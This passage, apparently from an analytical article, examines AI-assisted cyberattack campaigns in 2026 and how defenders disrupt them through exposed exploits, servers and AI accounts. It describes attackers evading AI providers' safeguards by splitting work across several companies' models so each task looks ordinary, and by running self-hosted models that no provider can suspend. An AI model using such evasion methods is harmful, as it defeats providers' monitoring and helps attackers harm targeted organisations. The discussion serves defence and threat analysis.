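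Those owners had been warned. PaperCut issued emergency patches on 27 August, as SC Media reports, five days before the launch. The patches also helped the attackers, whose agents compared the old and new versions to learn what had changed. Once a flaw is public, the attacker's total depends mainly on how many owners have not installed the fix.

Other attackers have automated this race. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) describes a system that compares widely used software before and after each patch, drafts an exploit and launches it without human help. Google's analysts say such tools leave obvious traces because they favor speed over stealth. That approach makes sense against thousands of slow defenders but not against a single alert one.

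Exploits written quickly also often fail. After PHP's developers patched two flaws in the programming language on 21 October, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days, and most of them didn't work.

### Exploits, servers, accounts and detection rules

A secret exploit is the most valuable thing that attacks in a campaign share. In May 2026, Google reported finding one that it believed an attacker had developed with AI and planned to use widely. Google thinks its discovery may have prevented the attack, in which case exposing the exploit once protected all the intended targets.

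Attackers now seem to replace lost exploits more quickly. According to Otto, Google counted 22 previously unknown flaws attackers used in August 2026, compared with 11 per month earlier that year and an average of eight per month in 2025. If an attacker has another exploit ready, exposing the current one interrupts the campaign but doesn't end it, so x should include only exposures the attacker can't work around.

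Defenders can link thousands of otherwise separate attempts through the servers that attackers use. Blackpoint began with one client's PaperCut server and traced the attack to a machine that held the target lists and tools for the whole campaign. GreyNoise had been tracking that machine since early July for attacks on other products, but the campaign still reached hundreds of organisations. Blocking the machine's address would have given only partial protection, because the attackers used a second machine for the main wave.

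Anthropic could interfere with all 30 of the espionage group's attacks at once through the group's AI accounts. Google has also disabled accounts and other assets linked to several campaigns, as SecurityBrief reports, and used what it learned to improve its models' safeguards. OpenAI's systems flagged and disabled an account that OpenAI links to the attacker in Unit 42's report, but that attacker relied mainly on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The PaperCut attackers ran a DeepSeek model inside OpenAI's agent software, so banning them from OpenAI's models would not have stopped them, and no company can suspend a model that runs on an attacker's own computers.

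Attackers can also split the work across AI models from several companies. Irregular's *From AI-assisted to AI-orchestrated* warns that each company may then see only tasks that look like ordinary security work. It argues that AI companies, large organisations and governments need to share information about suspicious patterns, because each may have too little of the evidence on its own.

Defenders already share some of what they find. Unit 42 passed its findings to fellow members of the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of security companies that use such reports to update their products. AWS published its FortiGate findings on 20 February, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Russian Cyber Threat Actor Uses GenAI to Compromise Fortinet Firewalls*, two days after the last activity it recorded. But AWS cautions that lists of known tools and addresses are of limited use against this attacker,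 who relied on programs that professional testers also use. It recommends looking for unusual behaviour instead, such as logins from unexpected places.

Nobody can yet estimate x well from published campaigns. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public list of attacks in which people used AI or probably did, had 177 entries for 2026 by 17 November, but it includes only attacks that somebody noticed and reported. In four of the five campaigns described here, researchers learned much of what they know because the attacker had left a server or control panel open to the internet. More careful attackers are probably missing from the record, which makes exposure look more common than it is.

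Those mistakes also had little to do with how many targets the attackers had tried. Unit 42 could read its attacker's files because the agent had published the attacker's entire home folder. The risk from a server left open grows with time, so an attacker who finishes 10,000 attempts in a day runs less of that risk than one who takes a month. Discovery also doesn't stop an attack unless somebody acts on it. Fagerland watched the agents break into online shops for about two weeks, and they kept going.
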